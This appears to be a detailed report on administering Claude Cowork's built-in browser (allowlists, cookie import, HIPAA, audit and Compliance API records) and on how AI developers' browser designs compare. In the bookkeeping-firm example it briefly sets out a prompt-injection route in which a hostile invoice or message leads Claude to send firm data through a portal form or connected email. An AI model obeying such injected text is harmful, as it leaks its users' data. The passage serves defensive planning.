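Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026) is stricter, recommending that most enterprises turn off both browsers or limit Claude to five to ten trusted domains. Harmonic sells help with securing Cowork, so it has a commercial reason to stress the risks, but a short list of sites causes little inconvenience if staff need only a few.

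Enterprise owners can use custom roles to give the extension only to some groups. Harmonic's list of the 19 permissions in those roles includes Cowork and the extension but not the built-in browser. Anthropic's *Enterprise configuration for Claude Desktop* doesn't list a setting for turning off the built-in browser on particular computers. An owner who wants only the accounts department to have the built-in browser may therefore have to limit Cowork to that department. On Team plans, the Cowork switch applies to everyone.

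Turning off Cowork's built-in browser doesn't affect Claude in Chrome, but it now restricts the browser in Claude Code. According to Anthropic, it had no effect on Claude Code as of 5 October. In the latest desktop app, it limits Claude Code's browser to local development servers, which programmers use to test a site on their own computers. If a company turns off Cowork's browser, its programmers may therefore no longer be able to open online documentation in Claude Code's browser.

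A company that wants to restrict only Claude Code's browser can leave the switch on and use one of two other settings Anthropic offers. One lets programmers visit outside sites but stops Claude from reading or acting on them, and the other blocks outside sites for both programmers and Claude.

### How the Enterprise default changed

At launch, the built-in browser and the Chrome extension were both off by default on Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic's help page from that day, and Anthropic wrote that administrators could turn the browser on. By 5 October, the browser and the extension were both on unless the organisation had turned them off. Harmonic dates the change to 10 September, which fits the dates of Anthropic's pages.

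An owner who read the launch post and decided to wait, but never turned the browser off, may therefore have it on without having chosen to. Anthropic doesn't automatically notify Enterprise users when an owner turns the browser on, and Harmonic advises owners to check the current setting. If the browser has been on since September, some staff may already have signed in to sites or imported logins.

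### Whether to allow cookie import

The "Import cookies from other browsers" setting appears only while the built-in browser is on. When an owner turns the setting off, the desktop app hides the import option from users and blocks any import. Most organisations have good reason to turn it off, because every site on the import list is selected by default, including banks and email.

The change can take up to an hour to reach a desktop app that is already running, so someone could still import logins until then. Cookies that staff have already imported remain, and Anthropic describes no way for an owner to clear them centrally. An administrator may be able to end everyone's sessions on the company's own services, but the company usually doesn't control a supplier's portal.

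Forbidding import stops staff from copying a dozen logins at once, but they can still sign in to sites by hand.

### One list of sites for both browsers

On the Claude in Chrome settings page, owners set an allowlist of sites Claude may open and a blocklist of sites it may never open. According to Anthropic, the same lists apply to Cowork's built-in browser, the Chrome extension and Claude Code's browser. Anthropic recommends starting with a restrictive allowlist and expanding it over time.

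An owner can't allow a site in the built-in browser and block it in Chrome, because the same list applies to both. For example, a company might want Claude to use its CRM only in Chrome, where staff can watch, and public shops only in the built-in browser. It can allow both the CRM and the shops, but it can't use the list to restrict each to one browser.

A company that relies on a blocklist should add banking sites to it. Anthropic's help pages are inconsistent about whether Anthropic blocks these sites by default, but Harmonic reported in September that Claude now only asks for permission to use them. According to Harmonic, Anthropic doesn't block healthcare sites or internal company tools by default either.

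The lists restrict only Claude. If an employee types a blocked address into the built-in browser, the page still loads, with a banner about the organisation's policy, but Claude can't use its tools there. To block employees too, a company needs its ordinary web filter. The pages load on the employee's computer, so a filter on that computer or the office network should apply to them.

Owners may also have set network rules for the code that Claude runs. Anthropic says these rules don't apply to Claude in Chrome or to web search, so they can't replace a site list. Claude may still be able to read a page outside the allowlist through web search, which owners can turn off separately.

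On a permitted site, the organisation relies on the approval modes to control what Claude does. An owner can remove Auto mode for everyone, but staff would then have to review actions themselves, which Anthropic's tests suggest people do badly. The default for connectors is stricter than on personal plans. Unless an owner changes it, members have to approve any tool that makes changes, such as one that sends email, again in each task.

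### What to tell staff

Staff should know which browser to use, which sites Claude may open and what the blocked-site banner means. They also need to know that a login in the built-in browser stays available to Claude after the task ends. If the owner has just turned off cookie import, staff should clear their browsing data, preferably the next day, when the change should have reached every app.

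Anthropic suggests that organisations pilot the extension by allowing only a few trusted sites and using their own IT controls to limit who can install it. Limiting installation doesn't work for the built-in browser, because it comes with the desktop app. A Team owner can still begin with a short allowlist, but everyone with access to Cowork will be in the pilot.

Staff should also use their work accounts, since the organisation's settings don't apply to personal Claude accounts. Harmonic recommends a network control that blocks personal accounts, but notes that Team plans can't use it. Anthropic's guide to configuring Claude Desktop describes a device setting, available to both Team and Enterprise administrators, that accepts only accounts from chosen organisations. Because the built-in browser exists only in the desktop app, this setting stops staff from using it with personal accounts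 on computers the company manages, but not on their own laptops.

### Organisations under HIPAA

A healthcare organisation that shares patient data with a supplier such as Anthropic generally needs a business associate agreement, a contract in which the supplier promises to protect the data. Anthropic includes one when the Primary Owner of an Enterprise organisation enables HIPAA in the organisation's settings. According to Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans*, the organisation can't then turn HIPAA off from its settings, and some other settings return to their defaults. Organisations on Team plans can't enable HIPAA.

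Enabling HIPAA turns off Cowork, its built-in browser, Claude in Chrome and cookie import until an owner turns them back on. Even then, Claude in Chrome can't open any site until an owner allows specific ones or changes the default site policy. Turning on either browser tool doesn't extend the HIPAA agreement to it. Anthropic says the agreement doesn't cover Claude in Chrome and recommends against using the extension on pages with regulated data.

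To bring Cowork under the agreement, the Primary Owner has to apply a further HIPAA configuration, which Anthropic currently offers only to organisations that have an account team. The agreement then covers Cowork sessions that run on the user's computer. Cloud sessions and the built-in browser become unavailable, no setting can turn them back on, and the Primary Owner can't remove the configuration. An owner can still allow Claude in Chrome, but the agreement doesn't cover it, so staff can't use either browser for patient records under the agreement. A clinic that wants the built-in browser for ordering supplies should decide whether it can do without it before applying the configuration.

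### What Anthropic records

Anthropic's audit log still doesn't appear to include Cowork's browsing. Only Enterprise owners can export the log, which covers the past 180 days. Anthropic's current list of logged events includes ones for sign-ins, invitations, projects, files and chats, but none specific to Cowork or its browser. The list could be incomplete, since its newest entries date from July 2025, but Harmonic also found no Cowork events in the log in September 2026.

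Enterprise customers can get more records from Anthropic by connecting their own software to the Compliance API. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced access to transcripts of Cowork sessions, including prompts, responses and tool calls. For a web task, the tool calls should show the steps Claude took, and their results should include any page text it received.

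The transcripts leave out images, according to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*. Since Claude works partly from screenshots, a reviewer may be able to see that it clicked a button but not what the page showed. The transcripts also omit what an employee did by hand in the browser. Anthropic doesn't mask web addresses, credentials or personal data in them, so a password someone typed into the conversation stays readable.

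Anthropic captures transcripts of sessions on users' computers only while the Compliance API is on. It keeps them for six years by default, or for 30 days in organisations with HIPAA enabled. Anthropic warns in its course for administrators that companies can't add missing transcripts later, so the Primary Owner should turn on the API before staff get the browser. Anthropic doesn't say in its technical documentation where to find a session that starts in the desktop app but runs in the cloud. An owner who uses cloud sessions should run one and check that its transcript appears.

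The Compliance API also records changes to the import setting, under the name `built_in_browser_data_import_enabled`. The audit log export has no separate event for these changes.

Team customers don't have the audit log or the Compliance API, but they can use OpenTelemetry, a standard format for sending activity data to a company's monitoring software. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* says the data include each tool Claude used, whether it worked and how the action was approved. Current versions of the app leave out web addresses unless the company turns on more detailed capture on its computers, and that setting doesn't add them for tasks started on the web or a phone. Anthropic's technical reference says the data also include steps that the action classifier blocked. Several blocks during one price comparison would be worth investigating.

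### A 50-person firm with three supplier portals

Suppose the bookkeeper works at a firm with 50 employees on a Team plan. The owner wants Claude to collect invoices from three supplier portals and use no other sites. The owner puts the portals on the allowlist first, because Anthropic doesn't explain whether the list remains editable once the Claude in Chrome extension is off. They then turn off cookie import and the extension, and ask Claude to open a fourth site to check that the block works. They also test a download from each portal, because a portal may keep its sign-in page or invoice files at another address.

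The browser and cookie import were on before the owner made these changes. Suppose six employees had already imported cookies for every site, including their webmail. Those logins are still in the built-in browser. Claude can't open the webmail because it isn't on the allowlist, but malware could copy the cookies, and Claude could use the logins if the owner later allowed the site. To remove them, each of the six has to clear the browsing data on their own computer.

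The bookkeeper then signs in to the portals by hand, which the rules allow. The allowlist doesn't distinguish between reading an invoice and ordering toner, so the firm would still need view-only accounts to keep Claude from placing orders.

Prompt injection also remains possible through an invoice or message on a permitted portal. The allowlist should stop Claude from pasting the firm's data into a form on the attacker's site. But an attacker with an account on one of the portals might get Claude to send the data through that portal's message form. If the firm has connected its email to Claude, the attacker could also try to get Claude to email the data, because the allowlist doesn't cover connectors. An employee would normally have to approve the email first.

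If a supplier asks about a strange order, the owner may have trouble finding out what happened. To the supplier, the order seems to come from the bookkeeper's computer and account, even if the bookkeeper started the task from a phone. The firm has no Compliance API transcript to check. If it set up OpenTelemetry with the default settings, the data may show that Claude was using a browser at the time, but not which site it opened. The owner would have to ask the bookkeeper for the conversation, which may have been deleted.

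## How far AI developers have moved away from Google Chrome

If the owner of the 50-person firm turns off the Chrome extension, Claude can still collect the invoices with Cowork's built-in browser. Before August 2026, Claude could rarely do this in Cowork without Chrome. OpenAI had added its own browsers to ChatGPT a few weeks earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI both still offer Chrome extensions, and Claude's new browser probably runs on code whose development Google leads, although Gizmodo concluded that Anthropic was cutting Google out.

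### Where the browser runs

An AI developer can give its agent a browser by adding an extension to the user's existing browser, releasing a complete browser, building one into its desktop app or running one on its own servers.

| Design | Examples | Who controls the browser | Where the logins are | Must the user's computer be on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension in the user's browser | Claude in Chrome, OpenAI's Codex extension | Google controls Chrome; the AI developer controls the extension | The user's Chrome profile | Yes, with Chrome open |
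| Standalone browser | ChatGPT Atlas (closed), Perplexity's Comet | The AI developer | The new browser's profile on the user's computer | Yes |
| Browser inside a desktop app | Cowork's built-in browser, the one in ChatGPT's desktop app | The AI developer | A separate profile on the user's computer | Yes, with the app open |
| Browser on the developer's servers | ChatGPT's cloud browser | The AI developer | The developer's servers | No |

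An AI developer that offers a Chrome extension depends on Google, which writes the browser, runs the store where people install the extension and decides what extensions may do. Google also has its own agent in Chrome, so it competes with the companies whose extensions it hosts.

A standalone browser avoids that dependence, but people have to give up the browser they are used to. A browser inside a desktop app is easier to get people to adopt because the bookkeeper can keep using Chrome and let Claude work in the panel. If the browser runs on the developer's servers, the bookkeeper can also shut the laptop, but the login to the supplier's portal is then on those servers.

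### OpenAI's nine months with Atlas

OpenAI has tried all four designs. It released Atlas, a standalone browser with ChatGPT built in, on 21 October 2025, at first only for macOS. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), new users could import their bookmarks, saved passwords and browsing history. Atlas needed all of these because it was meant to replace the user's everyday browser. Cowork's built-in browser can import only cookies and site data.

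Paying users also got a preview of agent mode, in which ChatGPT could open tabs and click through a task such as ordering the ingredients for a recipe. OpenAI barred the agent from running code in the browser, downloading files or installing extensions, and made it pause on sensitive sites such as banks to make sure the user was watching. Users could also run the agent logged out of their accounts, which gave them some of the isolation that Cowork's browser now has by default.

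In April 2026, 凤凰网 reported, OpenAI added a built-in browser to Codex. Voorhees describes it as a developer's tool, with features for inspecting and annotating web pages. In July, OpenAI extended the idea to office work, announcing ChatGPT Work, a built-in browser for the ChatGPT desktop app, and a cloud browser that runs on OpenAI's servers. It announced the end of Atlas at the same time.

Users had about 30 days to leave Atlas before it stopped working on 9 August. They had to export their bookmarks themselves, and OpenAI warned that open tabs and history might not transfer. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* explains how to import the bookmarks into Chrome, so some users probably went back to Chrome after the closure.

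OpenAI presented the closure as a way to use what it had learned. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) quotes OpenAI's James Sun crediting Atlas users who "took a leap of faith on a new browser". The article also connects the decision to a plan, reported in March, to combine OpenAI's products in one desktop app and drop side projects. Low use may have been another reason, but OpenAI's closure notice gives no user numbers.

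eWeek wrote that Anthropic seemed to be drawing the opposite lesson from Atlas's failure by not asking people to abandon their usual browser. OpenAI had already drawn that lesson. Its desktop app had a built-in browser more than a month before Cowork did, and the two companies now give their users similar advice. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends that browser for public pages and for work people want to keep inside the app. For tasks that need existing logins or open tabs, it recommends the Codex extension in Chrome.

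OpenAI's built-in browser supports password management, autofill and extensions, none of which Anthropic mentions in its help page for Cowork's browser. These features make OpenAI's browser more useful to a person browsing by hand, but extensions may also bring back some of the risk that Cowork's browser avoids by not connecting to the extensions in the user's Chrome.

### Signing in on OpenAI's servers

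ChatGPT's cloud browser differs more from Cowork's. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes it as running on a separate computer in the cloud, with its own cookies and none of the tabs, history or passwords from the user's device.

At first, the cloud browser couldn't have collected the bookkeeper's invoices. The July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that the browser worked only on public pages and that a task stopped if the site required a login. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI lifted this restriction on 25 August 2026, the day before Anthropic announced Cowork's browser.

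ChatGPT now pauses when it reaches a supported login page. A second model checks for signs of phishing in the request and the site that will receive the password. The user can look at the address and a preview of the form before entering the user name, password and any one-time code. These go directly to the remote browser, and the model carrying out the task doesn't see the user name or password. OpenAI says it doesn't store them.

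Claude offers something similar only through 1Password's integration with the Chrome extension. Both protections end once the site accepts the login, but OpenAI has ChatGPT ask for confirmation before payments, bookings and other actions that are hard to undo.

Where the session is kept also affects who could steal it. Malware on the bookkeeper's computer can try to copy cookies from Cowork's browser, but not from the cloud browser, whose cookies aren't stored on that computer. But a thief who gets into the bookkeeper's ChatGPT account might be able to use the portal at any hour, while a thief with a stolen Claude account would probably need Cowork's desktop app to be online. These are inferences from the two designs, and no published attack has tested them.

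MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes difficulty logging in to websites. The cloud browser didn't work in Safari on a Mac, and some sites blocked the login. On an iPhone, the tester logged in immediately to one site with a simple password form, and to Apple's affiliate dashboard after solving several CAPTCHA challenges by hand. Both logins then worked from the Mac too. This was one person's test the day after the release, so OpenAI may have fixed some of the problems since.

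Websites can also recognise the cloud browser more easily. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, it signs each request cryptographically, so a site can confirm that the visitor is ChatGPT and let it in. This addresses the kind of complaint Amazon made about Meta's Muse, which didn't identify itself. But sites can also use the signature to block ChatGPT.

The cloud design may also be harder to defend in court. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity partly because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, whereas OpenAI's cloud browser loads a shop's pages from OpenAI's servers. A court could still decide that the user is the one accessing the site, but OpenAI would need a different argument for that.

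### Comet and Google's own agent

Perplexity has kept its standalone browser, Comet. The company released it in 2025, first to subscribers on its most expensive plan, and made it free that October. In July 2026, The Next Web listed Comet among the products competing to browse for their users. In September, the month after Atlas closed, Forever Security tested Comet and Amazon filed a new complaint about it.

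Perplexity's position differs from Anthropic's because people have to change browsers to use Comet. Perplexity gets their ordinary browsing, as well as the tasks they hand to its agent, only if they switch.

Google doesn't have to persuade Chrome users to switch browsers. In January 2026 it gave paying subscribers in the United States auto browse, a feature that lets its Gemini model click and type in Chrome. With the user's permission, Gemini can also sign in with passwords saved in Google's password manager. Like Claude in Chrome, auto browse works in the profile the person already uses, but it doesn't require installing an extension.

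Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to want a browser outside Chrome. An extension that competes with a feature built into the browser is in a weak position, particularly if the browser's owner can change the rules for extensions. Anthropic doesn't give this reason in its launch post, where it discusses only which tasks need the user's own browser.

### Whether Anthropic is cutting Google out

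Gizmodo's claim is partly right. Someone who has never installed Claude in Chrome can now ask Cowork to compare prices or fill in a form without using Chrome or visiting Google's extension store. People who use Safari, Firefox or Edge gain most, since they previously needed Chrome for this kind of work. Anthropic also gains more control, because it can release new versions of the built-in browser through updates to its own app.

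Gizmodo also wrote that Anthropic took direct aim at Google in the launch post. In the sentences it quotes, Chrome appears only in the extension's name. Those sentences contrast the user's own browser with a separate one, and the contrast would apply whichever browser the user had.

Anthropic made the extension generally available on the same day as the built-in browser and told readers to install it from the Chrome Web Store, which fits the claim poorly. In August the extension still worked only in Chrome for Cowork tasks, although Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code lists Edge, Brave, Arc, Vivaldi and Opera as supported. If Anthropic were mainly trying to weaken Chrome, supporting more rival browsers in Cowork would be an obvious first step.

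People also keep Chrome for their own browsing. A bookkeeper who hands the monthly invoices to Claude still uses Chrome for everything else. Google may lose something when people stop visiting sites themselves, because Chrome leads them to Google's search page and its advertisements. But that is also true when Claude works in Chrome, since the bookkeeper doesn't look at the advertisements then. For Google's advertising business, whether people hand tasks to an agent probably matters more than which browser the agent uses.

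Google also owns part of Anthropic. In early 2025, Nover's *The Justice Department ends its attempt to make Google sell its AI* put Google's investment at $3 billion and its stake at 10%. The US government had wanted Google to sell that stake as part of an antitrust case about search. The government dropped this demand after Anthropic argued that losing Google's money would help OpenAI and Microsoft, but it kept trying to make Google sell Chrome, which a federal judge declined to order in September 2025. Anthropic has raised much more money since then, so the 10% figure is out of date. But as long as Google remains an investor, it can gain from Anthropic's success even when a task moves out of Chrome.

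### What Chrome's market share can show

Chrome's share of web traffic was close to 70% in July 2026, the month before Cowork's browser came out, according to figures from the analytics company Statcounter that Gizmodo cited. *Fresh stats reveal Chrome bouncing back in desktop browser market share* (Cubbins, 2026) reported that Chrome's desktop share recovered in October, while Edge's and Safari's fell from their September highs. The desktop figures are more relevant here because Cowork's browser doesn't run on phones.

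The October recovery doesn't prove that Claude's browser has done Chrome no harm. According to Statcounter's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company counts page views rather than people, using tracking code on more than a million websites. Someone who loads 500 pages in one browser and one page in another therefore adds almost entirely to the first browser's share. The company removes visits by bots and doesn't adjust its figures for the size of each country's online population.

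AI browsers make the figures harder to interpret because Statcounter counts some of them as Chrome. The AI browsers Comet, Atlas and Dia identify themselves to websites as Chrome, so someone who switched from Chrome to Atlas in 2025 still counts towards Chrome's share. Statcounter doesn't say how it counts Cowork's browser.

Suppose the bookkeeper loads 100 pages in Chrome in a day and Claude loads another 50, all on sites that Statcounter tracks.

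| Where Claude works | How Statcounter treats Claude's 50 pages | Chrome's share of the counted pages |
|---|---|---|
| The user's Chrome | As Chrome | 150 of 150, or 100% |
| The built-in browser | As Chrome | 150 of 150, or 100% |
| The built-in browser | As a bot, so it removes them | 100 of 100, or 100% |
| The built-in browser | As another browser | 100 of 150, or 67% |

Moving Claude's work out of Chrome changes the result only in the last case. If Cowork's browser identifies itself as Chrome, as the other AI browsers do, a large shift away from Chrome could leave its share visibly unchanged. Figures from Anthropic on how many tasks run in each browser would be much more informative, but neither its launch post nor its help page includes any.

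### Google's code in Claude's browser

Cowork's browser probably depends on Google at a lower level too. The Electron project lists Claude among the apps that use Electron, its framework for building desktop apps from web technology. Electron includes Chromium, so the Claude app already contains the code needed to display web pages. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, explained that some of the app's engineers had previously worked on Electron and preferred to build the app with it (quoted in Gruber, 2026).

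The browser panel very likely uses Chromium, because the app already includes it and adding a different engine would have taken extra work. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this, and it doesn't name the engine in its launch post or help page.

This would be normal for a new browser. Digital Matters' *Browser Engines in 2026* (2026) counts only three main browser engines. Chromium uses Google's Blink, as do Edge, Brave, Opera, Vivaldi and several others. Firefox uses Mozilla's Gecko, and Apple's Safari uses WebKit.

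Google has less control over Cowork's browser than over Chrome because Cowork's browser is built on Chromium, which is open source. Google can't remove the browser from a store or turn it off, and Anthropic doesn't need permission to use Chromium. But Google leads the Chromium project and does much of the work, so its decisions affect how websites behave in Cowork's browser. Anthropic could reject a change it disliked, but it would then have to maintain its own version of Chromium.

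When Chromium's developers fix a security flaw, Google can send the fix straight to Chrome users. For an Electron app, the fix normally has to go into a new version of Electron first, and then the app's developer has to release an update that includes it. If the panel works this way, people who rely on it have good reason to install Claude app updates promptly, because Claude may be opening unfamiliar pages in it all day.

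### The browser choice screen in the EU

TNW objected to the built-in browser on different grounds. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest technology companies, known as gatekeepers, to show people a choice screen listing competing browsers, so that they don't end up with the gatekeeper's own by default. TNW argued that a browser inside an app escapes this rule. Anthropic isn't a gatekeeper, and users never open the browser themselves, so no choice screen appears. In TNW's view, the industry is responding to the rule with browsers that users aren't asked to choose.

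TNW is right that the rule doesn't apply to Anthropic. Article 6(3) of the Act requires a gatekeeper to let people easily change the defaults that steer them to its own products, and to show a choice screen when someone first uses a search engine, virtual assistant or browser that the European Commission has listed for that gatekeeper. In its first decisions, in September 2023, the Commission listed Chrome and Safari as browsers, and Android, iOS and Windows as operating systems.

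But Cowork's browser hasn't replaced a choice screen people would otherwise have seen. Browser choice screens under the Act have mainly appeared on iPhones and Android phones, where Cowork's browser isn't available. The Commission's 2023 list didn't include macOS or Linux, two of the three systems the browser runs on.

The Act could apply to Claude in future. It covers virtual assistants, among other services, which it defines to include software that handles a person's requests and gives access to other services. That seems to fit an agent that opens websites. The Commission would normally look for at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, among other criteria, before presuming that Anthropic was a gatekeeper.

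Even then, Claude might not need to show a browser choice screen. Under Article 6(3), the browser prompt covers the default browser on a gatekeeper's operating system, while the prompt for a virtual assistant covers its default search engine. Anthropic would have to let people change a default that steers them to its own browser, but the Preferred browser setting already does something like that. Closing the gap TNW describes might therefore require a change in the law.

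In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to Android features that Gemini uses. The proceedings rely on Article 6(7), which deals with interoperability, although TNW attributes the EU's pressure on Google over assistants to Article 6(3). They concern what rival assistants can do on Android phones, not which browser an assistant opens on a laptop.

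eWeek agrees with TNW that the design avoids the Act but sees it as a benefit of a less demanding product. Anthropic doesn't ask anyone to give up their everyday browser, so it doesn't need to win the contest that the choice screen is meant to keep fair. This is the better description of the present situation. Someone who has chosen Firefox keeps it as the default for everything they open themselves, and they can watch Claude's browser in the side panel. TNW's suggestion that people never see it is wrong for anyone working in the desktop app.

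TNW's objection would become stronger if people handed over much more of their browsing. Users already do some of their reading in Claude's own panel without choosing a browser, because links that Claude puts in a conversation open there. The Preferred browser setting offers only Anthropic's browser and Chrome. A Firefox user on a Mac can copy logins from Firefox into the panel, but can't tell Claude to use Firefox.
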